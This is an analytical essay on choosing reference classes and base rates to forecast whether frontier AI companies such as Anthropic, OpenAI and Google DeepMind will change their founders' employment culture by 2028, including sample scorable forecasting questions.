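# Choosing reference classes for forecasting cultural change at frontier AI labs

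## What reference classes are, and which companies are being forecast

Reference class forecasting means predicting how something will turn out from how similar things turned out before. People use it for building projects, business plans and public policy, where past cases are plentiful. It is harder to use on the few companies that build the most advanced AI models, because people disagree about what those companies are similar to.

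Suppose two forecasters are predicting whether a particular AI company will, by the end of 2028, have dropped its founders' approach to hiring, keeping and supervising staff. One compares the company to startups that outgrew their founders' habits once they had thousands of staff, and she expects the same here. The other compares it to weapons laboratories, where scientists worked for decades at closed sites on government money, and he expects secrecy and official oversight to matter far more than growth. They may know the same facts about the company and still make different predictions, because they compare it with different things.

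A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to the present one to use their outcomes to predict its outcome. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. If, hypothetically, 30 of 100 comparable companies dropped their founders' way of employing people within two years, the two-year base rate is 30%. A forecaster who starts from that figure takes the outside view, while one who starts from the details of the case, such as the chief executive's character or last month's resignations, takes the inside view.

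The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained the difference with a story about a textbook, which he retold in a 2023 podcast interview excerpted on the economics blog Conversable Economist. About fifty years earlier, he was writing a high school text on judgement and decision making with a group at Hebrew University. The work was going well. He asked everyone to write down, separately, when they would hand a completed book to the Ministry of Education, and every answer was between one and a half and two and a half years. Then he asked one member, an expert on curricula, how other groups had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in less than seven or eight years, and few had taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's group slightly below average.

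The expert had written down an optimistic guess while knowing facts that contradicted it, and he didn't connect the two until Kahneman asked. The group then ignored his answer, which Kahneman called idiotic on his own part. This was an unusually easy case, because Kahneman had defined the outcome precisely and the right comparison group was obvious. Even so, nobody had counted the cases, and the base rate was only one man's recollection.

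The right comparison group for an AI company is not obvious. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is a company founded in 2021, a seller of software, an employer of several thousand people and a developer of technology that armies want. Each description puts it in a different class, and the classes give different base rates. Philosophers and forecasters call this the reference class problem. Narrowing the class does not solve the problem, because each added condition removes cases. If the comparison companies must also train leading AI models, almost none remain besides the companies being forecast.

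Kahneman advised picking more than one reference class and comparing their statistics, and he thought the Oxford project researcher Bent Flyvbjerg would advise the same. If the statistics roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right; otherwise, the forecaster has more thinking to do. This is sensible, but agreement is less reassuring when the classes overlap, because the same companies are then counted twice.

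Some people doubt that the method works for new technology. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that forecasts should start from a class of similar cases rather than an attempt to picture events. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that the experiments behind the outside view compared nearly identical things, such as one year's Christmas shopping and the next. The internet does not resemble the invention of agriculture that closely, and two people who each find their own comparison obvious have no way to settle which is better. This objection is strong against forecasts of what AI will do to the world, but weaker against forecasts about AI companies as workplaces. These companies recruit, pay, promote and lose people as other employers do, and there are records of how other employers have done so.

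The forecaster wants to predict a change in culture. Organizational culture is the set of values and norms that people in an organization widely share and act on. A value that executives announce but employees never see anyone act on is not part of the culture.

### The companies and their owners

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In December 2026 the American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and the AI business of SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba also count, because their best models are some months behind, though where to draw the line is a matter of judgement.

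The companies have very different owners. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before listing, adds that the company must also balance these against the interests of those whom its conduct materially affects. It gives the purpose in the company's charter as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

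How much this binds the company is less clear. "Balance" has no fixed weights. Guo, Ao and colleagues, in *Anthropic*, a profile for the research arm of an investment firm, describe the status mainly as a permission: the board still has a duty to increase profits, but it may legally put the mission first. A forecaster should therefore not assume that the legal form will keep the culture as it is. It protects directors who want to preserve something at shareholders' expense, and what they want to preserve is up to them. (The founders also keep just over half of the ordinary votes, and a trust chooses most of the board.)

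OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took the same legal form in an October 2025 restructuring and is controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The company is still private, but *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), its February announcement, reported $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia. Few startups have raised that much, or raised money from companies that also supply their computing. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026).

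Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent, so it has no shares of its own to sell, and its staff work under a large listed company's budget and personnel rules. Meta's AI division is in the same position. SpaceX is more unusual, a rocket company that acquired an AI business and then went public in June 2026. The Chinese developers vary just as much. Alibaba is a long-established listed group in online retail and cloud computing, while Moonshot is a startup founded in 2023. Chinese developers also hire in a different labor market, under a different government, so a base rate from Silicon Valley applies less well to them.

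Ownership matters to the forecast because it determines which events can happen to a company. A reference class of newly listed firms fits Anthropic now. It will fit OpenAI before the end of 2028 only if its listing goes ahead roughly on time, and it does not fit Google DeepMind. The relevant past cases for DeepMind are research divisions that their parent companies either reorganized or left alone.

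### How fast they have grown

Size also affects the comparison, and OpenAI and Anthropic have changed size very quickly. The Information, a technology news site, published headcounts for both in 2023. The latest figure for OpenAI from a major outlet is in a March 2026 report by Tetley (2026), who relayed it from the Financial Times, which cited two unnamed sources. The figures for Anthropic come from its listing documents. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives the most recent count, and *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives an earlier one.

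| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 | The Information |
| Later in 2023 | 770 | 300 | The Information |
| End of 2024 | | about 940 | EconoTimes |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | | Tetley |
| End of September 2026 | | about 5,300 | Nolan |

OpenAI's headcount grew twelvefold in about three years, and as of the March report the company planned to reach about 8,000 people by the end of 2026. Anthropic's headcount grew more than sixtyfold in under four years. Counts from the years before the filing are rough, though both companies clearly grew. Guo and colleagues put Anthropic at 1,097 people in 2025 and report a 471% increase since 2022. That implies about 190 employees in 2022, more than double The Information's figure for the start of 2023.

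The share of employees who are new matters more for culture, because those employees were not there when the founders set the company's norms. Even if nobody who worked at Anthropic at the end of 2024 had left, more than four in five of its employees in September 2026 had joined in the previous 21 months. By the same arithmetic, at least four in five of OpenAI's staff in March 2026 had joined after the 2023 count.

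Statements of intent were a poor guide to headcount growth. In November 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had gone from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year and had then deliberately slowed its hiring to protect quality. Guo and colleagues quote him as saying, "Talent density beats talent mass." Less than two years later the company was more than five times as large, though this does not show that its hiring standards fell. This growth is a reason for forecasters to give limited weight to what a founder says about hiring, even when the founder means it.

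Nolan reported that one risk Anthropic listed for investors was that its employees, many of whom joined for the safety mission, might come to feel that the company was not living up to its values. That could lower morale and lead employees to leave. Companies list even unlikely risks for investors, so the warning is not a prediction, but it closely matches the kind of change that a culture forecast is about.

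In the same article, The Information reported that two other AI companies had also grown quickly in 2023. Cohere went from 150 to 275 people, and Synthesia from 139 to 300. OpenAI's doubling was similar, while Anthropic grew much faster, to three and a half times its starting size. But the article was about a hiring boom, so The Information had good reason to pick companies that were growing fast. Anyone who used those four as the reference class for "AI companies in 2023" would have overestimated how fast the typical one grew. A reference class made up of famous startups has the same problem.

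### The dispute over the word "lab"

Some writers on AI safety want people to call these companies "AI companies", or simply tech companies, instead of labs. They concede that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind may once have been mainly research laboratories and still contain laboratories. But they argue that a laboratory does not sell software to hundreds of millions of users, retain lobbyists or raise tens of billions of dollars from investors, and that nobody called Facebook or Amazon a lab, although both employed many researchers. They think people still use the word because of marketing and historical accident, and that it makes profit-seeking corporations sound like harmless groups of scholars.

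The argument over whether to call these companies "labs" or "tech companies" is partly about public relations, but it is also about reference classes. Someone who hears "lab" thinks of Bell Labs or Los Alamos, while someone who hears "tech company" thinks of Google and Facebook at a similar age and will look up what became of employees there. Both have then chosen a comparison group based on the name, before examining any cases.

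There is good evidence for classing these labs as tech companies. On the cover of its registration statement, Anthropic gave its industry code as 7372, the US government's category for prepackaged software. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Constantin reported in December 2026 that a memo from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made "time-discounted revenue" the company's north star, a goal that a national laboratory would be unlikely to set. The term means that revenue counts for more the sooner it arrives.

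But research has not become a sideline the way it did at many older technology firms. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Researchers at a firm with that plan are likely to keep more bargaining power than they would at an ordinary seller of business software, which affects how the firm treats its staff. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. If so, the company's description of itself is not neutral evidence about which reference class it belongs in.

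A company can be unique as a whole and still be comparable to others on a particular measure, so calling these companies unique does not settle the dispute. "There has never been a company like Anthropic," wrote Fried (2026) in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*, citing its computing bills of almost $650 billion and its warnings to investors about existential risk. That is probably true of the company as a whole, but it has close peers in revenue per employee. The same article's chart of ten large American technology and media firms ranks Anthropic second, at $6.6 million, behind Nvidia at $7.2 million. A forecaster can still use the usual name, "frontier lab", without accepting the comparison it suggests, as long as they choose the comparison group by the feature that matters to the question.

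## Turning "culture change" into a question that can be scored

Forecasters need to settle what they are forecasting before they can choose a comparison group by the feature that matters. "The culture will erode" is too vague, because two people can watch the same company and disagree about whether it happened. Greg Smith, who resigned from the investment bank Goldman Sachs in 2012, wrote in the New York Times that he saw "virtually no trace of the culture" he had loved there. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) begins with his complaint, but adds in a footnote that Goldman was still one of the 100 best companies to work for, based on the average opinion of employees in a large survey. Anyone who had predicted that Goldman's culture would erode could have cited Smith as evidence, and a critic could have cited the survey.

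### The parts of a usable question

*Question writing and submission guidelines*, published by the forecasting site Metaculus, includes a test it credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock: could a genuine clairvoyant who read the question say definitively whether the event happened? "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test. The guidelines suggest replacing it with several narrower questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies before 2050. That question has a yes or no answer, although losing first place is not the same as declining.

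A question about a lab's culture needs a named organization, a measure that outsiders can observe, a threshold, a date, and a rule for unclear cases. The name needs care because Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging DeepMind with another research group, so older records under the name "DeepMind" describe a smaller organization. The threshold is necessary because almost any measure changes a little every year. Without a date, a prediction of erosion can never be scored as wrong, because the erosion could still happen later.

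People tend to neglect the rule for unclear cases until they need it. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product, for under $100, by the end of 2021. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, it was unclear near the deadline what counted as a restaurant, selling or "regularly", and an arbiter had to settle the bet.

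A precise rule can also fail if it doesn't match what people thought they were predicting. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a market on whether the US government would forgive student debt. The government granted relief, but the rules counted only forgiveness by law or executive order, so traders who had foreseen the relief lost money. Culture questions are especially prone to this problem because it is much easier to find something countable about a company than to show that the count has anything to do with its culture.

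### Announced values and the values employees see

A company's announcements about itself are the easiest thing to check, but there is good evidence that they are nearly useless. *The Value of Corporate Values* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2011), an early draft of the same research, examined the website of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and found that 85% posted corporate values. Innovation was the most common, at 80% of firms, followed by integrity and respect at 70% each.

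They then compared these lists with employees' answers to a questionnaire from the Great Place to Work Institute, a consulting firm that ranks employers. About 60% of invited employees replied, anonymously and directly to the institute. The economists sorted the survey questions under the same headings as the website values, putting "This is a physically safe place to work", for example, under safety. Across the 197 companies in both datasets, they found no correlation between announcing a value and employees' scores for it.

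Managers' scores matched the website no better than other employees' scores did, which is evidence against the explanation that executives held the values but failed to pass them on to staff. Companies that spent more on research were more likely to advertise innovation, and the employee scores were correlated with profitability, so neither set of data was pure noise.

One limit of this result is that companies had to apply to take part in the survey, so the sample leans towards employers who care what their staff think. Their average scores were also bunched closely around 4 out of 5, which makes any correlation harder to detect. The result doesn't show that companies were lying, either. Guiso and colleagues point out that a firm may have a strong habit of cooperation and leave it off the website because customers have no interest in it. Still, later research produced a similar result. MIT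 Sloan reports that Donald Sull compared how heavily some 500 large companies weighted particular values with how well employees said the companies lived up to those values, and found a correlation of about zero.

A forecasting question about an AI lab's culture should therefore not resolve based on the lab's mission statement. A lab could keep its charter unchanged until 2028 while its employees stopped believing that anyone acted on it, or it could rewrite the charter for legal reasons without changing daily work.

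Employee surveys are much better evidence, because employees see how their managers act. But survey answers suffer from the halo effect, in which one good impression raises a person's answers to every question. Someone who has just had a large pay rise may give the company higher marks for honesty, teamwork and safety. In the 2011 draft, employees' overall opinion of their company had a correlation of between 0.83 and 0.96 with each of the nine value scores (1 would be a perfect match), so the nine scores together contain little more information than one.

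In the 2013 version, Guiso and colleagues treat each recorded score as the sum of a true score and a halo that is the same for every question. Suppose a rising share price adds 0.3 points to every answer at a lab. The integrity score goes from 4.0 to 4.3, and the physical safety score from 4.2 to 4.5. The gap between the two is still 0.2, so the whole rise in integrity could be halo. The economists corrected for this by controlling for the answer on physical safety in their statistical models and, in other versions of the models, for the answer to "I can be myself around here".

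The correction works only if the halo affects both answers equally and the control question is unrelated to integrity. A question about physical safety is a reasonable control in an office of programmers. "I can be myself around here" is a riskier control at a lab where many people joined for the mission, because a real change in values could change that answer too.

The larger problem is that even if a lab surveys its staff every quarter, outsiders see the results only when the company releases them or someone leaks them. At the time of the study, the Great Place to Work Institute let companies take part only if they had been in business for at least seven years, so Anthropic, founded in 2021, would not have qualified until 2028.

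### Reviews, interviews and conduct on record

Anonymous employer reviews are the closest public substitute for a survey. On the website Glassdoor, employees rate their company from one to five on its culture, senior management, pay and work-life balance. *Do Employees Cheer for Private Equity?* (Gornall, Gredil and colleagues, 2021) used more than three million of these reviews to study how employee satisfaction changes when investors buy a company mostly with borrowed money. Satisfaction with pay fell by 0.083 points on average, and satisfaction with culture by slightly more.

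The obvious weakness of employer reviews is that reviewers choose themselves. Marinescu, Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews*, explain that people with extreme opinions are more motivated to post than people with moderate ones. *Reducing Bias in Online Employer Reviews* describes an experiment in which reviews were more negative when participants could decline to write one than when they could not. Employers sometimes try to inflate their ratings, and Glassdoor posts an "Inflated Reviews" alert on a company's page when it has evidence of this.

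A steady bias matters less when the question is about change, because it affects the earlier and later ratings alike and mostly cancels out. A change in the mix of reviewers is a bigger problem. Gornall and colleagues found that long-serving employees were the most unhappy after a buyout, while people hired afterwards showed no effect. This matters a lot for Anthropic and OpenAI, where most of the staff are recent arrivals. Their average rating could hold steady even if nearly everyone who remembered the old culture thought it had gone.

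Researchers can also interview a company's leaders and code their answers into fixed categories. This captures things that ratings miss, such as whether founders expected people to stay for the money, the work or the colleagues. But leaders may describe the company they meant to build. In the 2011 draft, Guiso and colleagues found that managers scored their companies between 3.6% and 7.5% higher than other employees did, depending on the value, with a gap of 5.9% for integrity. Those were managers of all kinds answering an anonymous survey. Founders speaking on the record, with investors listening, have more reason to overrate their companies, so the survey gap probably underestimates the bias in their interviews.

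The remaining kind of evidence is the public record of what a lab publishes, who leaves, and how it changes its safety commitments. Outsiders can check and date all of these without permission, but the reasons behind them are often unclear. A senior researcher may leave on principle or because a stock market listing has made her rich. A lab may publish fewer papers because it has become secretive or because its competitors copy them.

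Safety commitments look like the most direct evidence, since labs write them down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the documents in which twelve AI companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria and a scale from 0% to 100%. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or lower on risk culture, meaning whether awareness of risk is part of everyday work.

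The researchers graded documents rather than behavior, and they warn that a company may do more or less than it writes down, so the scores don't establish that eight of the companies have a poor risk culture. Nvidia had the highest score for risk culture, 75%, partly because its framework describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineers. Anthropic got 50% for mandatory training in information security, which is a small part of what most people mean by a safety culture. xAI, now part of SpaceX, also got 50%, partly for saying that it might survey its employees. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's testing, although it had promised in its framework to share test results.

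Changes to these documents are slightly more informative than their scores. In the third version of its framework, Google DeepMind changed a statement that it "will" update its safety arguments to say that it "may" do so if it considers this necessary. xAI made similar changes in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally and, unlike the other two companies, explained its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can loosen its public wording while tightening its internal practice, and outsiders usually can't tell.

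Better evidence would require access to labs' internal information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors should see labs' governance records, interview their staff, and periodically assess slow-moving matters such as safety culture in depth. If labs accept such audits and publish comparable results, forecasters could use those results in place of most of the measures above. For now, forecasters have to base their questions on public information.

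### Three questions written out

The first sample question uses employer reviews. *Will current employees' average Glassdoor rating of Anthropic's culture be at least 0.3 points lower in 2028 than in 2026?* Each average covers reviews posted in that calendar year, as they appear on the site on 31 January 2029. The question is void if either year has fewer than 100 such reviews, if Glassdoor posts an inflated-reviews alert for Anthropic covering either year, or if the site stops publishing the rating.

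The minimum number of reviews makes it unlikely that chance will decide the answer. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is a guess. With 100 reviews in each year, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.2 × √(2/100), or about 0.17 points. If nothing had changed, a drop of 0.3 points or more would still occur about 4% of the time. With 25 reviews a year, the figure would be about 19%. The threshold is also demanding because it is roughly three times the average fall after a buyout.

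The second question is about documented conduct. *Will Google DeepMind weaken its Frontier Safety Framework by 31 December 2028?* The answer is yes if at least three commitments in the last version published in 2026 have been dropped or made optional in the last version published by the deadline, for example by changing "will" to "may". It is also yes if Google withdraws the framework without replacing it. A commitment that moves to another public Google document counts as kept. Three readers named in advance settle disputes by majority vote. Given the record so far, a forecaster should start with a fairly high probability, but a yes would be weak evidence about how people at the company work.

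The third question is the one that later sections use throughout. *Will the lab have abandoned its founders' employment blueprint by 31 December 2028?* The forecaster puts one lab's name into the question and writes a separate question for each lab. An employment blueprint is the founders' set of assumptions about why people join and stay, how the company selects them and how it controls their work. The rules are as follows:

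- Two coders, whom the question's author names in advance, work separately from leaders' interviews, job advertisements and employees' accounts. They assign each of the three parts of the blueprint to a category from a list fixed before the question opens, once for the lab's first two years and once for 2028.
- The answer is yes if at least two of the three parts have changed category.
- A third coder decides any part on which the first two disagree. A part with too little evidence counts as unchanged.
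- If the lab merges or changes its name, the question follows the group that trains its leading models. If no such group exists at the deadline, the question is void.
- The coders publish their answer by 30 June 2029.

This question requires more judgement than the other two, and the coders will have to rely partly on what leaders say. But it concerns how a company actually employs people, and researchers have asked much the same thing about startups, so there are past cases to count. The answer also doesn't depend on whether a change is good or bad. It could be yes for a lab that replaced its founders' informal supervision with proper procedures, even if that made the lab safer.

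The wording includes changes that have already happened, so before looking for a base rate, a forecaster should check whether the lab still has its founders' blueprint in December 2026. If it does, the forecaster needs the chance of a change in about two years. If it dropped the blueprint long ago, the only uncertainty is whether the lab will return to it. The past cases also have to use the same threshold as the question. A study that counts a company as changed when only one of the three parts has changed will give too high a base rate for this question, so the forecaster will have to lower it.

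## Deciding which features a comparison group must share

To find a base rate for the question about founders' employment blueprints, a forecaster has to choose past organizations that resemble the lab. Any two organizations have many features in common, but a shared feature matters only if it changes the chance of the outcome.

In an invented example, a forecaster has records of 200 companies, 60 of which dropped their founders' blueprint within two years. If 30 of the 100 software companies and 30 of the 100 others dropped it, being in software makes no difference, and excluding the others would only discard useful evidence. But if 45 of the 100 fastest-growing companies dropped it and only 15 of the 100 slowest-growing did, growth makes a large difference, and the forecaster should compare a fast-growing lab with the fast-growing companies.

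Forecasters rarely have such counts before they choose, so they rely on a theory of what causes the outcome. The essay *Multitudinous outside views*, by an experienced forecaster, illustrates this with the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un's chances of staying alive. Male life expectancy in North Korea is 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Someone who thinks dictators usually die for political reasons would set those figures aside and look at other dictators.

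A resemblance with no mechanism behind it can support almost any conclusion. In the dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, Plato notes that waking comes out of sleep and wants to reason about life and death in the same way.

### A feature that looks relevant and one that is easy to miss

Industry is the obvious feature to match on, and analysts routinely match on it when valuing companies. In *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021) tested whether this works on records of 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019. For each firm, they collected past firms that resembled it on one characteristic and used the spread of those firms' sales growth as the forecast. If such forecasts are sound, about 10% of real outcomes fall below the forecast's tenth percentile, 25% below its twenty-fifth, and so on.

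The best characteristic for forecasts one year ahead was the change in a firm's operating margin (operating profit as a share of sales) over the previous six years. Forecasts based on it missed the correct percentages by 0.17 percentage points on average, compared with about one point for forecasts based on detailed industry codes. Grouping by industry was also the worst of the main methods at three and five years, though it did relatively better at ten.

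The result is a good reason not to assume that a lab belongs with other AI companies, or even with other software companies, although an error of one point is still small and the result concerns sales growth rather than culture. Suppose a company selling accounting software had Anthropic's growth, investors and founders. Like Anthropic's founders, its founders couldn't interview 5,000 employees. Whether a company makes AI would affect this forecast only indirectly, for example through how hard rivals compete for the same researchers.

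Whether employees can afford to leave is easier to overlook. Two startups may be the same size and age, but early staff at one hold valuable shares that they can't yet sell and would partly lose by resigning, while early staff at the other sold theirs last year. If those at the second company dislike a new way of working, they can quit without losing shares, and their replacements will never have known the old way. Standard company profiles list size, age and industry, but seldom this difference. Anthropic's stock market listing moved it towards the second company's situation.

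### Seven features and how each could change a culture

In *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) interviewed 76 project managers to find out what makes two projects similar. They settled on six properties and tested the resulting forecasts on 52 real projects. A forecaster of culture can begin similarly, by listing features that could plausibly affect how a company employs people. The seven features below rest on reasoning about mechanisms, and a forecaster with a different theory might choose others.

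Growth in staff has the most direct effect. The founders of a 50-person company can interview every candidate and notice who is struggling. At 5,000 people they can do neither, so recruiters select people against written criteria, and managers supervise them through grades, reviews and procedures. Selection and control are two of the three parts of the blueprint, so growth alone could resolve the question as yes, even if nobody at the lab decided to change the culture. Fast growth also leaves new employees to learn how to behave mainly from each other.

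The source of funding matters because funders can set conditions. Venture capital funds have to return money to their own investors, usually within about ten years, so they want a sale or a stock market listing. A parent company can move a research group's budget to product work. Governments often attach fixed pay scales to their funding. Funding also affects why people join, since shares that might multiply in value attract different applicants than a public-sector salary does.

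Founders who control a majority of the votes can refuse changes that investors want, so founder control should make imposed changes less likely. But no one can stop these founders from replacing their own blueprint if they change their minds. Anthropic's founders have such a majority, whereas Alphabet can overrule the founders of Google DeepMind.

Some organizations can't release a product until an outsider agrees. A pharmaceutical company needs a regulator's approval to sell a new drug, so it hires people who can produce the evidence the regulator requires, and it gives some of them the authority to delay a launch. If governments took the same power over AI models, labs would probably need similar staff, and they would supervise work more formally. A customer who can cancel a contract has a weaker form of this power, because the seller may find another customer.

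When work is secret, managers have to decide who may know what and whom they can trust with it, which affects both control and selection. Secrecy may also change who applies, because a scientist who can't publish can't build a reputation outside the company, and the pay or the mission has to make up for that. It also makes forecasting harder, because secretive organizations leave fewer public records from which to count outcomes.

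The ease of changing jobs can preserve a company's culture or weaken it. Managers will hesitate to take away something a researcher values if they expect her to have a rival's offer within a week. But once people leave, the company loses the employees who would have defended the culture.

The severity of possible harm probably has the least effect on culture by itself. A danger that nobody has yet experienced changes daily work only if managers, funders or regulators act on it. A serious accident could make them act quickly, but such accidents are rare, and a two-year forecast should include only the chance that one happens within that period. Governments also tend to impose secrecy or approval rules on the most dangerous work, so some of severity's apparent effect comes from those rules.

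The effects of features that occur together are hard to separate. Weapons laboratories combine secrecy, government money and the possibility of terrible harm. If their employment practices turned out to change slowly, a forecaster couldn't tell which of the three was responsible, or whether to expect the same at an AI lab, which shares only some of them.

### When no group matches

No past organization matches a frontier lab on all seven features, but *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to think that the labs can still be compared with other organizations. The researchers asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate how unique their project was, from one to ten, then looked for precedents for the 59 projects that scored seven or higher. They found similar projects in the same organization or industry for every one. On average, cost overruns were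 five percentage points larger for each extra point of claimed uniqueness. The managers gave their ratings after the projects had finished, though, so some may have called a project unique because it had gone badly. Precedents are also much easier to find for an IT system than for a frontier lab such as Anthropic.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a Swedish official who had to estimate the financial risk of dismantling the country's nuclear power plants. No country had yet carried out a planned program like this, and Flyvbjerg at first said that he couldn't help. But the official had noticed that consultants put the risk of cost overruns below the figure for ordinary roads and railways, which made no sense because people have been building those for centuries. The official instead used the transport figure as a minimum, and the approach became national policy.

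A mismatched group can therefore still give a lower or upper bound on the probability of a change, if the forecaster knows whether the mismatch raises or lowers that probability. If startups that grew tenfold often dropped their founders' blueprint, a lab that grew sixtyfold should be at least as likely to do so, other things being equal. But Anthropic's founders have kept more control than many startup founders do, which could lower the probability.

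### Weighting cases by similarity

Requiring a match on every feature quickly shrinks the comparison group. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) gives 20 to 30 past projects as the usual minimum for getting started. Suppose a forecaster has 200 cases, and each feature is present in half of them, independently of the others. Requiring three features leaves about 25 cases, and requiring all seven leaves one or two. The alternative is to keep the imperfect matches and give them less weight.

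Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, ran two tests of how best to use past cases. One was on private equity, which involves buying stakes in companies to sell later at a profit. Forming a reference class led to better results than relying on a few analogies the decision maker already knew.

McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, an article for executives, describes an exercise of this kind at a private-equity company. A group forecast the return on a current investment by tracing the steps needed to meet its targets, and the median forecast was about 50%. They then filled in a table of similar types of investment, with the average return on each and how the current investment compared in quality. Their initial forecast was more than double the return on the most similar investments. The investment was still running, so the exercise shows how far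 the inside and outside views can differ, but not which was right.

The other test was on film revenues, and it introduced what Lovallo and colleagues call similarity-based forecasting. Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, describe its use on 19 films in wide release. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect films that have already come out, with their box-office revenues.
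2. Give ordinary moviegoers a short summary of the new film's plot, stars and other main features, and ask how similar it is to each of the earlier films.
3. Multiply each earlier film's revenue by its similarity rating.
4. Add up the results and divide by the sum of the ratings.

The forecast is (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …), where s is an earlier film's similarity rating and y is its revenue. On average, these forecasts were twice as accurate as those based on expert opinion and standard regression, which fits a formula to past films. They were especially good at identifying films that would earn little.

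The same formula gives a probability when y is 1 for a company that dropped its blueprint and 0 for one that kept it. Suppose raters score three past companies 8, 5 and 2 for similarity to the lab, and only the company that scored 8 dropped its blueprint. The plain base rate is one in three, or 33%. The weighted rate is 8/15, or 53%. Three companies are far too few for a real forecast, but the example shows how much the ratings can change the estimate.

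The gains will probably be smaller with AI labs. Moviegoers' tastes decide what a film earns, so films that seem similar to them may well earn similar amounts. People's sense of how much Anthropic resembles Bell Labs has no such connection to what will happen at Anthropic. Raters may also know what became of a famous company and let that influence how similar they think it is. Removing names and outcomes from the case descriptions would help.

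Forecasters with enough data can replace ratings with measurements. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) describes a method that ranks all the companies on each feature, adds up each company's differences in rank from the target, and keeps the companies with the smallest totals. Close matches on most features can therefore make up for a poor match on one. Theising also found that condensing many features into a few summary scores improved the sales forecasts by 38% to 71%, depending on how far ahead they looked. That analysis used more than 300,000 yearly company records. A forecaster with a few hundred startups and a handful of laboratories has to judge which features matter, because so few cases can't be relied on to show it.

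### How far the choice of class moves a forecast

Planners of public works often add a percentage, called an uplift, to a project's budget, based on the overruns of past projects in the same category. *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”* (2026), an article for project managers, regroups a set of US mass transit projects by physical features instead of official categories such as light rail and metro. A clustering program, which sorts cases into groups with similar measurements, grouped the projects by track length, number of stations, proportion underground and type of trains. The program did not use costs or delays, so the projects' outcomes could not influence the grouping.

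The projects and their final costs were the same as before, but the new groups had different spreads of cost and delay, so the uplifts changed too. The article doesn't say by how much. Theising and colleagues give figures for Amazon, comparing two classes starting from its 2018 results. About 17% of past companies with a similar change in operating margin increased their sales by more than 10% a year, after inflation, over the next five years. Among very large companies, about 6% did. Both classes reasonably describe Amazon, but the estimated chance of rapid growth is about three times as high with the first as with the second.

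A forecaster who publishes a single base rate for a lab, without the rate from a second reasonable class, hides about this much uncertainty.

### Two errors in choosing a class

A common error is to use whichever cases come to mind. The head of a major film studio told McKinsey Quarterly that he typically forecast a film's revenue from one comparable film and had never used more than two. Google and Bell Labs come to mind because they were unusually successful or important, while a startup that kept its founders' habits for six years and then quietly closed is unlikely to. Theising and colleagues make a related criticism of the private-equity and film experiments, in which people chose comparable cases subjectively and may have favored those that were easiest to recall.

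The remedy is to take the cases from a complete list compiled for another purpose, such as every company that received venture funding in one region in a given year. The list should date from before the outcomes, because many companies disappear. In the data that Theising and colleagues used, only 48% of the yearly company records had a matching record ten years later. A class drawn from companies that still exist would miss many of those without a match, and they may have changed differently from the survivors.

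*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says the hardest and most time-consuming part of reference class forecasting is finding good past projects with valid data. But in 2004 Kalev Sepp, a former US special forces officer, needed little more than 36 hours to assemble, by himself, a class of 53 counterinsurgency conflicts to compare with the war in Iraq.

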